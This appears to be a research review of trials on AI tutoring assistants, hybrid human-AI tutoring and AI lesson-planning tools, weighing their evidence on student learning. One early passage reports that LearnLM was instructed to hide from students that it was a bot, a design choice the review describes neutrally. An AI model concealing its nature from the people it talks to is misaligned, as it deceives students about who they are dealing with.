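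In the supervised chats, the platform gave LearnLM the question, the student's answer and the misconception behind it. LearnLM's instructions were to write short, Socratic messages, which lead students to the answer through questions, and not to give the answer away. The tutor then approved each draft, edited it or wrote a new one. Tutors were supposed to keep revising until they would be happy to send the message as their own.

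Students knew that their tutors might use AI, but not when. The chat looked the same either way, and LearnLM's instructions were to hide that it was a bot. This makes the comparison fairer, because students couldn't try harder for one kind of tutor than the other. It also means the results may not apply to a tool that students know is an AI.

The percentages below are adjusted for how well students had done before the trial.

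| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try at the same question | Right on any later question on the topic | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Students were clearly more likely to correct a mistake after either kind of chat than after hints. That is a weak test of learning, since a student who has just discussed a question with a tutor ought to get it right. The first question on the next topic is a better test, because students answered it before getting any help with it. Students who had worked with LearnLM did nearly as well on these questions as those who had needed no help on the previous topic, who got 69.0% right.

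LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors on this test was 5.5 points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better by any amount, however small. They call the trial exploratory, and the result is promising but needs a larger trial to confirm it.

The comparison also leaves out students who didn't start the next topic on the same day. Students started it after 75% of the chats with a human alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. The gap could be chance, but the supervised LearnLM chats may have taken longer, as they did when the tutors later role-played some sessions. If slower students ran out of time more often with LearnLM, the remaining LearnLM students would have been a slightly stronger group, which would explain some of the 5.5-point difference.

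### What the tutors changed

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. Including drafts with only one or two characters changed, usually to delete an emoji, raises this to 76.4%. These small edits are mildly reassuring, because a tutor who deletes an emoji has presumably read the message. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44%. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had understood the point and wanted to leave. In one case, a student had chosen the right answer and LearnLM drafted a message asking the student to explain why it was right. The tutor replaced the request with the explanation. By the standards of Wang and colleagues, the tutor had swapped a high-quality strategy for a low-quality one. The tutor may still have been right, because a bored student who is about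 to leave won't learn much from another question. Nobody tested whether edits like this helped students or stopped the questioning too early.

Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or corrected something about the context, and 20% changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had already helped, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

The LearnLM Team also reports only five factual errors and no harmful messages. In one error, LearnLM drafted "three numbers" and the tutor corrected it to two. In another, it put a stray foreign word in a message about triangles. But the team searched for errors only among the drafts that tutors had edited, then divided by all 3,617 drafts to get an error rate of 0.1%, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and approved. The true rate may well be low, but this audit doesn't show how many of LearnLM's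 errors the tutors caught, which is the *q* in the formula for a team's accuracy.

### Who writes first

The two designs leave tutors with different work.

| | Tutor CoPilot | LearnLM on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI writes | When the tutor asks | Before every message |
| What the tutor sees | Three replies with different strategies | One reply |
| Easiest thing for the tutor to do | Write their own message | Approve the draft |
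| Who identifies the misconception | The tutor, with help from the AI if wanted | The platform, from the wrong answer |
| Tutors in the trial | About two years at the company on average | Qualified teachers |

With Tutor CoPilot, Owen's tutor at least has to notice that he is stuck and decide whether to ask for help. Seeing three replies side by side also makes it obvious that there is more than one way to respond. In about 70% of sessions, tutors did all the work themselves, so they kept practising. But nothing made them think before pressing the button, and they could press it at every mistake and send the top suggestion. An independent-first procedure would require tutors to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which Tutor CoPilot doesn't do.

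With LearnLM, the tutor starts from a finished message and decides whether it is good enough. This is easier than deciding what to say to Owen, and a tutor can do it without working out what he misunderstood. But every student gets the AI's questions, including students whose tutors would never have asked for suggestions. If the drafts are better than what the tutor would have written, drafting every message for approval should help students more than offering suggestions only on request. It probably also gives tutors less practice at diagnosing mistakes, though no trial has compared the two designs directly.

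Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ways to question or explain from supervising LearnLM, and one compared it to watching another teacher. Another said she used to try to identify the misconception herself, but LearnLM's drafts led her to ask students why they chose their answer. For Owen, that question could show whether he misunderstands brackets or is only clicking through. Tutors can evidently learn from good drafts, at least when they also tutor without them on the same day, as these tutors did.

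This is only what a few tutors said about themselves. One also admitted she was disappointed whenever a chat came without AI suggestions, which could mean she liked the convenience or was starting to depend on it. A survey in the Tutor CoPilot trial found no difference between the groups in tutors' confidence at recognising mistakes or in how effective they felt at helping students fix them. Nearly all of them already rated themselves highly, so the survey could hardly have detected an improvement. A proper test would take the AI away from both groups for a few weeks and compare their students' results.

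### What supervision added

Neither trial included a group in which the AI tutored students alone, so both can show human augmentation but not synergy. Without a supervisor, LearnLM's students might have scored lower than 66.2% on the next topic, because frustrated students would have given up. They might also have scored the same, or higher if tutors had cut off questions that students needed. A reader of Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, a post about the results for teachers, objected that students in the supervised chats were in effect getting two tutors. That's a fair description, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

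The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* suggests from the LearnLM results that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own, even though a qualified teacher checked every message in that trial. The same group's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) is more cautious, saying that current research supports using AI to make tutors more effective but not to replace them. That caution is sensible, but the LearnLM trial doesn't show that replacing the tutors would have led to worse results.

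Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports on a recent study in which an AI tutor, working without a supervising tutor, was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, with Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human teacher or a web search without AI features. The analysis covered the answers of 149 students. The AI may have helped students keep trying, but the teachers did better at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress. The AI, the students and the tasks all differed from those in the Eedi trial, so the result isn't evidence of how LearnLM would have done alone.

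Eedi has since run a larger trial with Google DeepMind. The planned sample in the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), was about 1,200 students in ten UK schools, and Eedi's *Launched* reports that 1,525 started. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout: standard written and video help, a human tutor alone, a supervised AI with access only to the current question, or a supervised AI that also has the student's history. The last group may show whether access to this history solves the problem for the tutor who wanted to greet returning students. The main outcome is a standardised maths test at the start and end of the term, which measures learning much better than performance on the next question on the platform.

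Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any by early December. It also announced an American trial for 2026 with Imagine Learning, an education company. The larger UK trial should show whether the supervised AI outperforms human tutors again, but it still has no unsupervised AI group. Tutors also rotate among the groups from day to day, so if they learn better questions from the AI's drafts, they will use them in the chats they run alone, and the AI's measured advantage will shrink.

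## How can human tutors and AI divide their time among students?

In a 45-minute lesson, a teacher with thirty students has an average of 90 seconds for each. With hybrid tutoring, the teacher doesn't have to divide the time equally, because the software keeps everyone practising. The teacher can spend ten minutes with a student who is stuck on brackets and none with one who is doing fine. The AI teaches students directly, rather than drafting messages for a tutor to approve, and the teacher decides whom to help, when and for how long.

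### From an alert to a conversation

Tutoring software records every attempt, hint request and pause, so it can flag several kinds of trouble. *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms*, by Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, describes a system that alerted teachers when students sat idle, answered in rapid bursts, abused hints, avoided hints, made many errors even after hints, or persisted without getting anywhere. Owen would trigger one alert by clicking through hints to reach the answer, and a different one by making the same mistake ten times without ever asking for a hint.

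An alert about a student may have a cause unrelated to maths. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes a seventh-grader whom the software flagged as possibly off task. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student's partner had broken up with them the weekend before, and the teacher offered them a day off maths.

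Teachers seem to want evidence of how students are thinking more than a judgement of whether they have learned. In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) asked five maths teachers which superpowers would help them in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes. Knowing whether a student had really learned something, which most such software estimates, ranked lower than most of the other common ideas.

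### Smart glasses that showed who was stuck

Those interviews led to Lumilo, a program for Microsoft's HoloLens smart glasses. A teacher wearing them saw icons above students' heads, such as a red question mark over someone unlikely to master a skill without more help. The teacher could select a student to see the skills they were struggling with and examples of their recent errors. Teachers often used the examples to second-guess the software's diagnosis. The main experiment, published in 2018, used no language models. The students practised with Lynnette, a tutoring program for linear equations.

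The experiment involved 343 middle school students in 18 classrooms, taught by eight experienced teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to one of three conditions. In the first, the teacher walked around as usual, without glasses. In the second, the glasses let the teacher view any student's screen from a distance but showed no alerts or analysis. In the third, the teacher had the full version of Lumilo. Students took a 15-minute test, practised for two lessons and took another test.

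Students learned the most with the full version. Part of the benefit came from the glasses alone, possibly because students behaved differently when they knew the teacher could see their screens. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that students were less likely to try to "game" the software even when the teacher had only the basic glasses. A school might get some of that benefit by showing the teacher everyone's screen on a laptop.

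The glasses also tracked where teachers stood. With the full version, teachers spent much more time with students who had scored low on the first test, and those students improved more than similar students in the other conditions. Students with high first scores did about as well in every condition, so getting less of the teacher's attention doesn't seem to have hurt them. Without the alerts, students who already knew more tended to gain more from the software.

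During Lumilo's classroom trials, the average visit lasted about 24 seconds, though teachers often came back to the same student. Many visits involved no maths explanation, only encouragement or a question like "So what should you do next?" Visits may not have been the main way teachers helped, and some teachers gave feedback from across the room. In data from ten of the classes, Karumbaiah and colleagues found that students learned more when the teacher opened their detailed analysis more often, but visits didn't predict learning after accounting for this. The link between opening the analysis and learning is only a correlation, and teachers sometimes looked up several strong students in a row to judge how the class was doing.

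The experiment covered two lessons on one topic, and each condition had only about six classrooms. It didn't test whether teachers became better or worse at spotting stuck students without the glasses. Lumilo never became an ordinary classroom product. The Hechinger Report quotes the view that the glasses were too heavy to wear for long. A successor has US government funding until June 2027, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

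### A tutor every other day

A school can also fix the division of time in advance. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?*, tested a maths programme run by the non-profit Saga Education in which four ninth-graders shared a table with one tutor. Two worked with the tutor while the other two practised on ALEKS, a program that picks problems to suit each student, and they swapped every day. Every student got the same amount of time with the tutor, so nobody had to decide who needed help most.

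In 2018–19, the researchers used a lottery to offer tutoring places among 2,005 students at six schools in Chicago and New York. New York principals could depart from the lottery but mostly followed it. Students offered a place scored 0.19 SD higher in maths at the end of the year than those who weren't. About a fifth of those offered a place never attended, and the estimated gain for those who did was 0.23 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Midway through the following year, when the students no longer had the tutor, their maths grades were still higher, by about 60% as much as at the end of the tutoring year. This is decent evidence that they performed better unaided.

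An earlier Saga programme gave each pair of students a tutor every day and raised scores by an estimated 0.28 SD. The alternating version needs half as many tutors, and Bhatt and colleagues put the saving at about 30% per student, though their central cost estimates, $2,200 for the alternating version and $3,500 for daily tutoring, imply 37%. The difference between the alternating version's 0.23 SD and the earlier 0.28 SD could easily be chance, but the figures come from separate trials, and no one has randomly assigned students to one version or the other.

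The study compared the programme with normal schooling, not with ALEKS alone or a tutor alone. The programme usually replaced an elective such as a foreign language or study hall, so participants got an extra period of maths every day. Some of the gain may come from the extra time.

To estimate how much the ALEKS software contributed, the researchers compared groups of students with higher and lower use. Each extra hour was associated with 0.007 SD of additional gain, or 0.20 SD at the average of 29 hours. This probably overstates the software's effect, since it would mean the tutors contributed almost nothing. The places where students used ALEKS most probably also ran the programme better in other ways.

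### Remote tutors and missed sessions

Remote tutors are easier to find and don't have to travel, but the best-known trial of them during the school day found a much smaller effect. *The Effects of In-School Virtual Tutoring on Student Reading Development* (Ready, McCormick and Shmoys, 2024) studied 1,777 children in grades 1 to 4 at six Californian charter schools. Live tutors taught reading through the online platform BookNook. After about ten weeks of tutoring, children in the classes assigned to it were 0.05 SD ahead of the others. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse gave the study its top rating for design in May 2026.

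The two results don't show that remote tutors are worse, because the trials differed in other ways. The BookNook children completed an average of 13 half-hour sessions, or six and a half hours with a tutor, while a Chicago student with perfect attendance would have had around 70 hours. The trials also covered different subjects and age groups, and BookNook didn't divide the teaching between software and a person.

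Ready and colleagues also report a gain of 0.26 SD for children who completed at least 20 sessions, about as large as the Saga result. This figure is essentially the 0.05 SD average divided by the share of children who attended that often (20%). It is right only if the other 80% gained nothing, even though many of them attended between 10 and 19 sessions. The same method gives 0.08 SD for children who completed at least 10 sessions.

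### Approaching some students and waiting for others

Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, gave some students more human attention than others. The study included 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American middle school. In the autumn they practised maths on IXL, an adaptive program, without tutors. In the spring, university students joined their practice over Zoom twice a week.

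Tutors offered help unprompted to students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test. Each of these tutors had about four students, which allowed roughly seven and a half minutes per student in a half-hour session. Students at or above the median worked alone unless they asked for help, and about ten of them shared one tutor.

The main results come from the 287 students whose earlier scores were closest to the median. Compared with the autumn, they spent 25% more time practising and became proficient in 36% more skills. The researchers also report 61% more growth on MAP, a standardised test that students take several times a year. Growth rose from about 1.3 times the national norm to 1.9 times, which is an increase of 61 percentage points but a relative increase of a little under half. In test points, the increase is about two, or between 0.1 and 0.2 SD.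 Among all the students with scores, growth rose by only 26 percentage points, which could have been chance.

| Growth relative to the national norm | Autumn, software only | Spring, with tutors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers, whom tutors approached | 1.19 | 2.18 | +0.99 |
| Higher scorers, who had to ask | 1.46 | 1.70 | +0.24 |

Most of the improvement was among the students whom tutors approached. The difference between the two changes, 0.75, has a *p*-value of .065. If the two approaches worked equally well, a gap at least this big would occur about 6.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The higher scorers' own increase could also be due to chance, so it is hard to say that the policy raised both groups' test scores. On IXL itself, the higher scorers gained slightly more skills than the lower scorers did.

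No group of students went without tutors in the spring, so anything else that changed after the winter could have caused the improvement. Students may have got used to IXL, or their teachers may have started preparing them for the state test. The winter MAP score is also a weak point because it ends the autumn period and starts the spring one. Suppose a student's scores should be 220, 224 and 228, but a bad day in winter lowers the second to 222. Growth then appears to jump from 2 points to 6, although the student learned at a steady rate. One student's bad day wouldn't matter, but a bad testing week for the whole school would create the same false jump in the overall results.

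It's also not obvious why only grades 5 and 8 improved so much, since every grade had the tutors. Between winter and spring, average scores rose by 13 points in grade 5 and 7 points in grade 8, but by only 3 points in grades 6 and 7, where the national norms are 4 and 3 points.

The design is stronger for comparing the two kinds of tutoring. Students just below and just above the median are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in growth at that point would probably be due to how the tutors treated them. The researchers found no clear difference there and take this as a sign that the median was a sensible dividing line. This is weak evidence, because with so few students the estimate is compatible with a large advantage for either approach. The lower scorers also got several times as many minutes with a tutor, so even a clear advantage wouldn't show whether they benefited from being approached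 or from getting more help.

### How long a tutor should stay

In *Brief but Impactful*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) matched recordings of remote tutors' visits at another middle school with records of 191 students' work in MATHia, the current version of Cognitive Tutor. Students completed 61% more correct steps per minute during a visit than at other times. The increases were associated with the timing of visits and were larger later in a lesson, when students who had seen no tutor were slowing down.

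Correct steps during a visit are a poor measure of learning. In the conversations that went with the biggest boosts, tutors typically broke the problem into instructions such as "subtract 84 on both sides". A student who follows those instructions will complete many steps, but this only shows what the student can do with a tutor's help. The 61% also excludes about a quarter of conversations, in which the student did nothing in the software within a minute, although the results held up when the researchers allowed five minutes.

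Borchers and colleagues suggest that tutors with little time should make several short visits instead of one long one. Short visits give more students some help, and students kept up their pace slightly better after them. These are better reasons than the one Borchers and colleagues give, which is that a 10-minute visit raised the rate of work by 41% and a 20-minute visit by only 48%. Those figures are averages over the whole visit, so ten minutes with each of two students would add as many steps as 8.2 minutes of ordinary work, while twenty minutes with one student would add as many as 9.6 minutes.

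Having more tutors seems to help students complete more work. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring*, a 2023 comparison at three sites, found that students completed more of the software's lessons per hour with one tutor for every four students than with one for every eight.

### Do weaker students need the human more?

Gurung and colleagues think that stronger students can make good use of the software's hints and feedback, while weaker students also need motivation and explanations that it doesn't provide. An earlier study by some of the same researchers matched similar students with and without human tutors. Students 1 SD below average gained an extra 0.15 SD on state tests from having a tutor, but there was no clear effect across all students.

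One version of this explanation is that weaker students don't practise enough unless someone supervises them. They did use ALEKS slightly less in the Saga trial. Students whose earlier reading scores were 1 SD lower spent 1.6 fewer hours on it, out of an average of 29. In the Gurung study, tutors raised practice time by about the same amount in both groups. If the lower scorers did gain more on the test, extra practice time isn't the reason. Better explanations from the tutors might be, but the study had no recordings of what they said.

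In the Saga trial, where everyone had equal time with the tutor, students gained between 0.22 and 0.24 SD whichever quarter of the class their earlier maths scores put them in. This suggests that weaker students don't get more out of each hour with a person, although they may have learned more from the tutor and less from ALEKS, so that the two differences cancelled out. BookNook's effect didn't vary with earlier scores either, though K-12 Dive reports that children well below grade level benefited particularly from one-to-one online reading tutoring in Kansas City.

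Lumilo suggests a simpler reason for sending teachers to weaker students, which is that stronger students can manage without them. This justifies the policy even if an extra minute of help benefits everyone equally. But it isn't a good enough reason to rely on last year's test to decide who can manage, as the Gurung study did, because a strong student can get stuck on brackets too. Asking for help also requires good learner judgement, since students first have to realise they're stuck. Live alerts could catch some of the students who don't.

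*Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) is the most direct randomised test of adding a person to help struggling students who use practice software. It studied Toronto students in grades 4 to 8 who were falling behind on Khan Academy, a free practice website used in their classes. The study randomly offered some families a weekly online session at home, in which a volunteer would join the child while they did work their teacher had already set. Students with the offer scored 0.055 SD higher in maths than those without it, but the true effect could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.20 SD.

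Many students hardly saw their tutor. In the first year, only 45% attended at least one session. Simpler enrolment and a standing weekly appointment raised that to 83% in the second year, but even students who had started attended in only about two weeks out of five. Attendance can also be low when sessions are held at school, where a third of the BookNook children completed fewer than ten sessions. Almost half of the variation in their attendance was between supervised rooms, so attendance probably depended a good deal on the adults responsible for getting children to their sessions.

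## Do students gain when teachers prepare lessons with AI?

Teachers who prepare lessons with AI save time, but it is much less clear whether their students benefit. Two trials in England measured the time saved but didn't test students. In a trial in Turkey that tested students, motivation fell and average exam results didn't clearly change. Early results from Bogotá suggest a gain in maths, but the evidence is still weak.

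### What teachers save

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, and another foundation commissioned the trial. The researchers randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, when preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. They asked teachers in the other half to avoid generative AI. The trial lasted ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, and teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary.

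In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes the other teachers spent.

The time saving is surprisingly large given how little the teachers used ChatGPT. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers used it for about a third of these lessons, typically just for a quiz or an activity idea. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all the work from that third. Teachers probably already had slides for many lessons and used ChatGPT for the ones that still needed planning. They also knew they were testing a tool that might save them time, which could have affected their diary entries.

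A newer trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides free teaching materials in England. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the trial involved 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in autumn 2025. Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, who could use other AI tools.

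The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF)'s *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. To account for the 24% saving in preparation time, or 49 minutes, those lessons would normally have to take more than three times as long to prepare as the average lesson, and Aila would have to cut that time to zero. Lessons planned from scratch do take longer, so Aila probably saved some time. The full 49 minutes is harder to believe, even though the EEF gives the result a high security rating.

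In both trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston point out that these teachers may also need to do more work to check what the AI produces. Some of the extra time they saved could therefore come from skipping checks they should have made.

### Good worksheets and good lessons

In the ChatGPT trial, a panel of science teachers ranked the quality of a sample of lesson resources without knowing how they were made. The researchers found no difference between the two groups. In *Teachers using ChatGPT*, the Education Endowment Foundation advises caution about this result because participating teachers sent in fewer resources than the researchers had hoped for and chose which ones to send.

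The panel also judged only the resources, not the lessons taught with them. The SCALE Initiative summarises the evidence as showing that teachers spent less time on planning without reducing lesson quality, but a ranking of worksheets and quizzes can't show how good the lessons were. A teacher might put 3(x − 2) = 12 in a quiz because she expects some pupils to expand the bracket as 3x − 2, and she has already planned how to respond. A chatbot could give the same question to a teacher who hasn't thought about that mistake. She would be less ready to respond to it, but a panel couldn't tell that from the quiz. In *History with HAL 9000*, Miller reports a similar worry about being less prepared to respond when pupils answer an AI-made quiz.

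Testing the pupils might have picked up that difference. In their study plan for the ChatGPT trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues list planning time, resource quality and use of the tool as outcomes, but they include no measure of what pupils learned.

### What happened to students in Turkey

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured the effect on students in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026). They studied 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 middle and high schools in a private chain in Turkey. In spring 2025, they gave a randomly chosen group of teachers a planning tool for ten weeks, while the others taught as usual. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed the Turkish curriculum. Some of the teachers who received it also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it.

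Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower on average, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average achievement didn't change significantly. However, many students scored close to the top of the exams, so slightly worse lessons might not have lowered their marks.

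Among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to the study's estimates, which Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good*. The fall in achievement would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The researchers found no reliable harm among students of stronger teachers, and possibly a small benefit. An outside body ran the standardised exams, so the result can't come from weaker teachers marking differently.

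Barshay (2026) explains in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool they liked. All of these figures therefore measure the effect of receiving this particular tool, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. If many of the comparison teachers were using ChatGPT anyway, their students may have had some of the same problems, and the trial would underestimate the harm. But the problem could also lie in this tool, and teachers with a better one might get different results.

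Motivation fell further when teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. This is a little odd, since the tool should have made the least difference to teachers who would have used AI anyway. Perhaps the tool led them to hand over even more of their preparation, but that's a guess.

### Did weaker teachers use drafts without revising them?

Sungu's explanation, reported by Barshay, is that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker teachers may be more likely to use it unchanged. This is plausible, and some of the usage data fit it. Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, notes that about two-thirds of conversations with the tool were about producing materials. Half of all conversations contained at most two requests from the teacher, so teachers often weren't developing a lesson through a long exchange.

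But a teacher who has only a short conversation with the AI may still revise the draft afterwards. Someone who asks for a worksheet, pastes it into a document and rewrites half of it would record only one request. In the English ChatGPT trial, teachers rarely asked for changes either, and the panel saw no loss of quality. The figure of two requests covers all the Turkish teachers together, so it doesn't show whether weaker teachers revised less than stronger ones.

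A proper test would compare what the AI wrote with what each teacher handed out, and check whether weaker teachers made fewer changes. Sungu and colleagues couldn't do this because they neither analysed the materials nor observed the lessons.

The harm might also depend more on the students than on the teachers. The researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, so a good teacher with a struggling class could easily end up in that group. Poet and Aston found that ChatGPT's normal writing style was too dense for many younger secondary pupils unless the teacher specified a reading age. If the Turkish tool's writing was also too dense, the same worksheet could do more harm in a struggling class than in a strong one, even if both teachers used it without revision.

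The easy exams might also exaggerate the contrast. More students of stronger teachers were probably near full marks, so a loss was less likely to show in their scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also fell among students of lower-performing teachers, and an exam's maximum score doesn't limit how confident students say they are.

Pedro describes another mechanism, which doesn't depend on poor drafts. Teachers prepare themselves to teach partly by choosing examples and anticipating mistakes, and a teacher who accepts a finished lesson may skip that thinking. Their explanation could then be worse even if the worksheet is excellent. Sungu also suspects that AI-written material lacks the teacher's own voice, which could make lessons duller. Either mechanism could affect students without changing how a panel ranks the resources.

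### Who keeps the time and who bears the loss

Sungu and colleagues describe the result as a principal-agent problem. In economics, this arises when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has different incentives and does work that the principal can't fully see. Here the agent is the teacher, who decides how much thought to put into a lesson, and the principals are the students, who are affected by that decision.

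Suppose a teacher needs an hour to prepare a lesson for 30 students. Using an AI draft unchanged takes 20 minutes, but the lesson is less clear, and each student needs three more minutes of study to learn the same material. Revising the draft takes 35 minutes and removes most of the problems.

| How the teacher prepares | Teacher's time saved | Extra study per student | Extra study for the class | Overall gain or loss |
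|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the lesson alone | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Revises an AI draft | 25 min | 0.5 min | 15 min | +10 min |
| Uses the draft unchanged | 40 min | 3 min | 90 min | −50 min |

The revised draft is best overall. The unchanged draft saves the teacher 15 more minutes, but the class loses another 75 minutes, so a teacher who values a student's minute at less than a fifth of their own will prefer the unchanged draft.

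Teachers needn't be selfish for this to happen, because a loss of three minutes per student is easy to miss, and a teacher who doesn't notice it will act as if it were zero. In Turkey, teachers with the tool didn't on average change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, even though their students reported enjoying lessons less. Teachers who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic, perhaps because they had started to see the downsides, while lighter users became more optimistic.

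The example also assumes that the teacher keeps all the time saved. Teachers in the English ChatGPT trial typically said they used the time for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their overall workload. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload but only a third said it had reduced their hours, so some of the saved time must go into other work. The class may get back more than it lost if the teacher spends 20 of the 40 minutes helping students who are stuck, but neither the teacher nor the students gain much if the time goes on paperwork.

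### A finished plan before the novice has a view

Preservice teachers are supposed to be learning to plan lessons, and unlike experienced teachers, they have taught few lessons they can compare with an AI plan. In *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, Pang, Zuo and Li (2026) studied five third-year students in a Chinese maths teaching programme who had spent only two weeks observing in schools.

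Each student planned a lesson with Doubao or DeepSeek, two Chinese chatbots, while software recorded the screen. About two weeks later, the researchers replayed parts of the recordings and asked the students why they had made particular choices.

One participant, T1, asked the AI for a complete lesson on the properties of parallelograms. She scrolled through the answer once and pasted all of it into her document. She later wrote that she "was not very sure that it was a good design", but had accepted it because the overall framework seemed fine.

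The plan had the teacher demonstrate two proofs. Whether students should watch a proof or attempt one is among the main decisions in a lesson like this, and T1 had accepted the plan's approach before considering that choice. When she later considered it, she kept the first demonstration but had students work out the second proof in groups, because they could reuse the idea of congruent triangles. The complete plan didn't stop her from thinking, but she had to notice a choice that wasn't obvious in the finished text.

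Another participant, T3, divided the lesson into four parts before opening the chatbot and asked it to fill them in one at a time, so he kept control of the overall structure. Near the end, he was short of time and unsure how to design a hands-on activity, so he accepted the AI's version without his own reason for choosing it.

Pang and colleagues identified 34 decisions across the five participants. They coded 16 as "retained", meaning the participant had a reason independent of the AI and acted on it. Another 12 were "shared", meaning the participant set limits or made a choice, but the AI supplied the substance or the confirmation. The remaining 6 were "ceded", meaning the participant used AI content without evaluating it, or saw a problem and left it.

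Three of the ceded decisions came from one participant, T4. In one case, he noticed that the plan listed students' likely wrong answers but not how the teacher should respond to them. He meant to come back to this and apparently forgot. This seems a weak example of ceding a decision to AI, because he could have forgotten the same thing in a plan he wrote himself.

The way participants checked facts is more worrying. T2 suspected that some of the content on slope belonged to a later grade, so she asked the same chatbot when schools teach it and kept material because of its answer. T3 asked the chatbot whether its curriculum information was current. In four decisions, participants asked the AI to check content it had produced, and in three of those they kept the content because the AI confirmed it. They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they checked with the source least likely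 to give them independent evidence.

Knowing the maths may not be enough to prevent this. Before choosing the five participants, the researchers tested 42 preservice teachers, who averaged 7.2 out of 8 on questions about slope and functions but only 3.9 out of 9 when asked to find faults in AI-written explanations of school maths. The tests weren't equally hard, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, 3.9 is closer to the score for criticising each explanation superficially than to the score for finding a real mathematical problem in each.

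The study covered only five cases and had no comparison group planning without AI, so it can't show that using AI made anyone's plan worse or meant they learned less about planning. Nobody taught the lessons, so it can't show whether students gained either. But it shows why counting edits is a poor way to measure teacher judgement. Someone can request many changes without questioning the basic design, or keep the AI's wording after checking it carefully.

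### Early gains in Bogotá

*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports better results from maths teachers in low-income areas of Bogotá, Colombia. Its tool, ShaIA, needs more input from the teacher before it produces a plan. The teacher describes the class, chooses 10 to 15 factors that affect how its students learn, and selects teaching strategies for them. Teachers also received training through workshops, school visits and webinars.

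In August 2025, the researchers offered the programme to 70 of 158 schools, chosen at random. By November, students in schools with the programme were about 0.20 standard deviations ahead in maths. IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that students got 34.8% of answers correct with the tool and 31.6% without it, after nearly equal scores at the start.

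The size of that gain is doubtful. The November tests covered only 29 schools, which the researchers chose by convenience rather than at random. Some schools had also declined the programme, and a few from the comparison group had taken their places. In the 20 tested schools that kept their original random assignment, the estimated gain was 0.06 to 0.13 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also report an estimate of about 0.4 SD, but it depends on just eight schools, and they treat it as an upper bound.

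It's also unclear what could have produced a gain so quickly. Three-quarters of the teachers used ShaIA at least once, and those who did averaged about nine uses. IPA reports that teachers' accounts of their planning time and classroom practice hardly changed. Schools where teachers used the tool more and attended more training had better results, but keener teachers might have got better results anyway.

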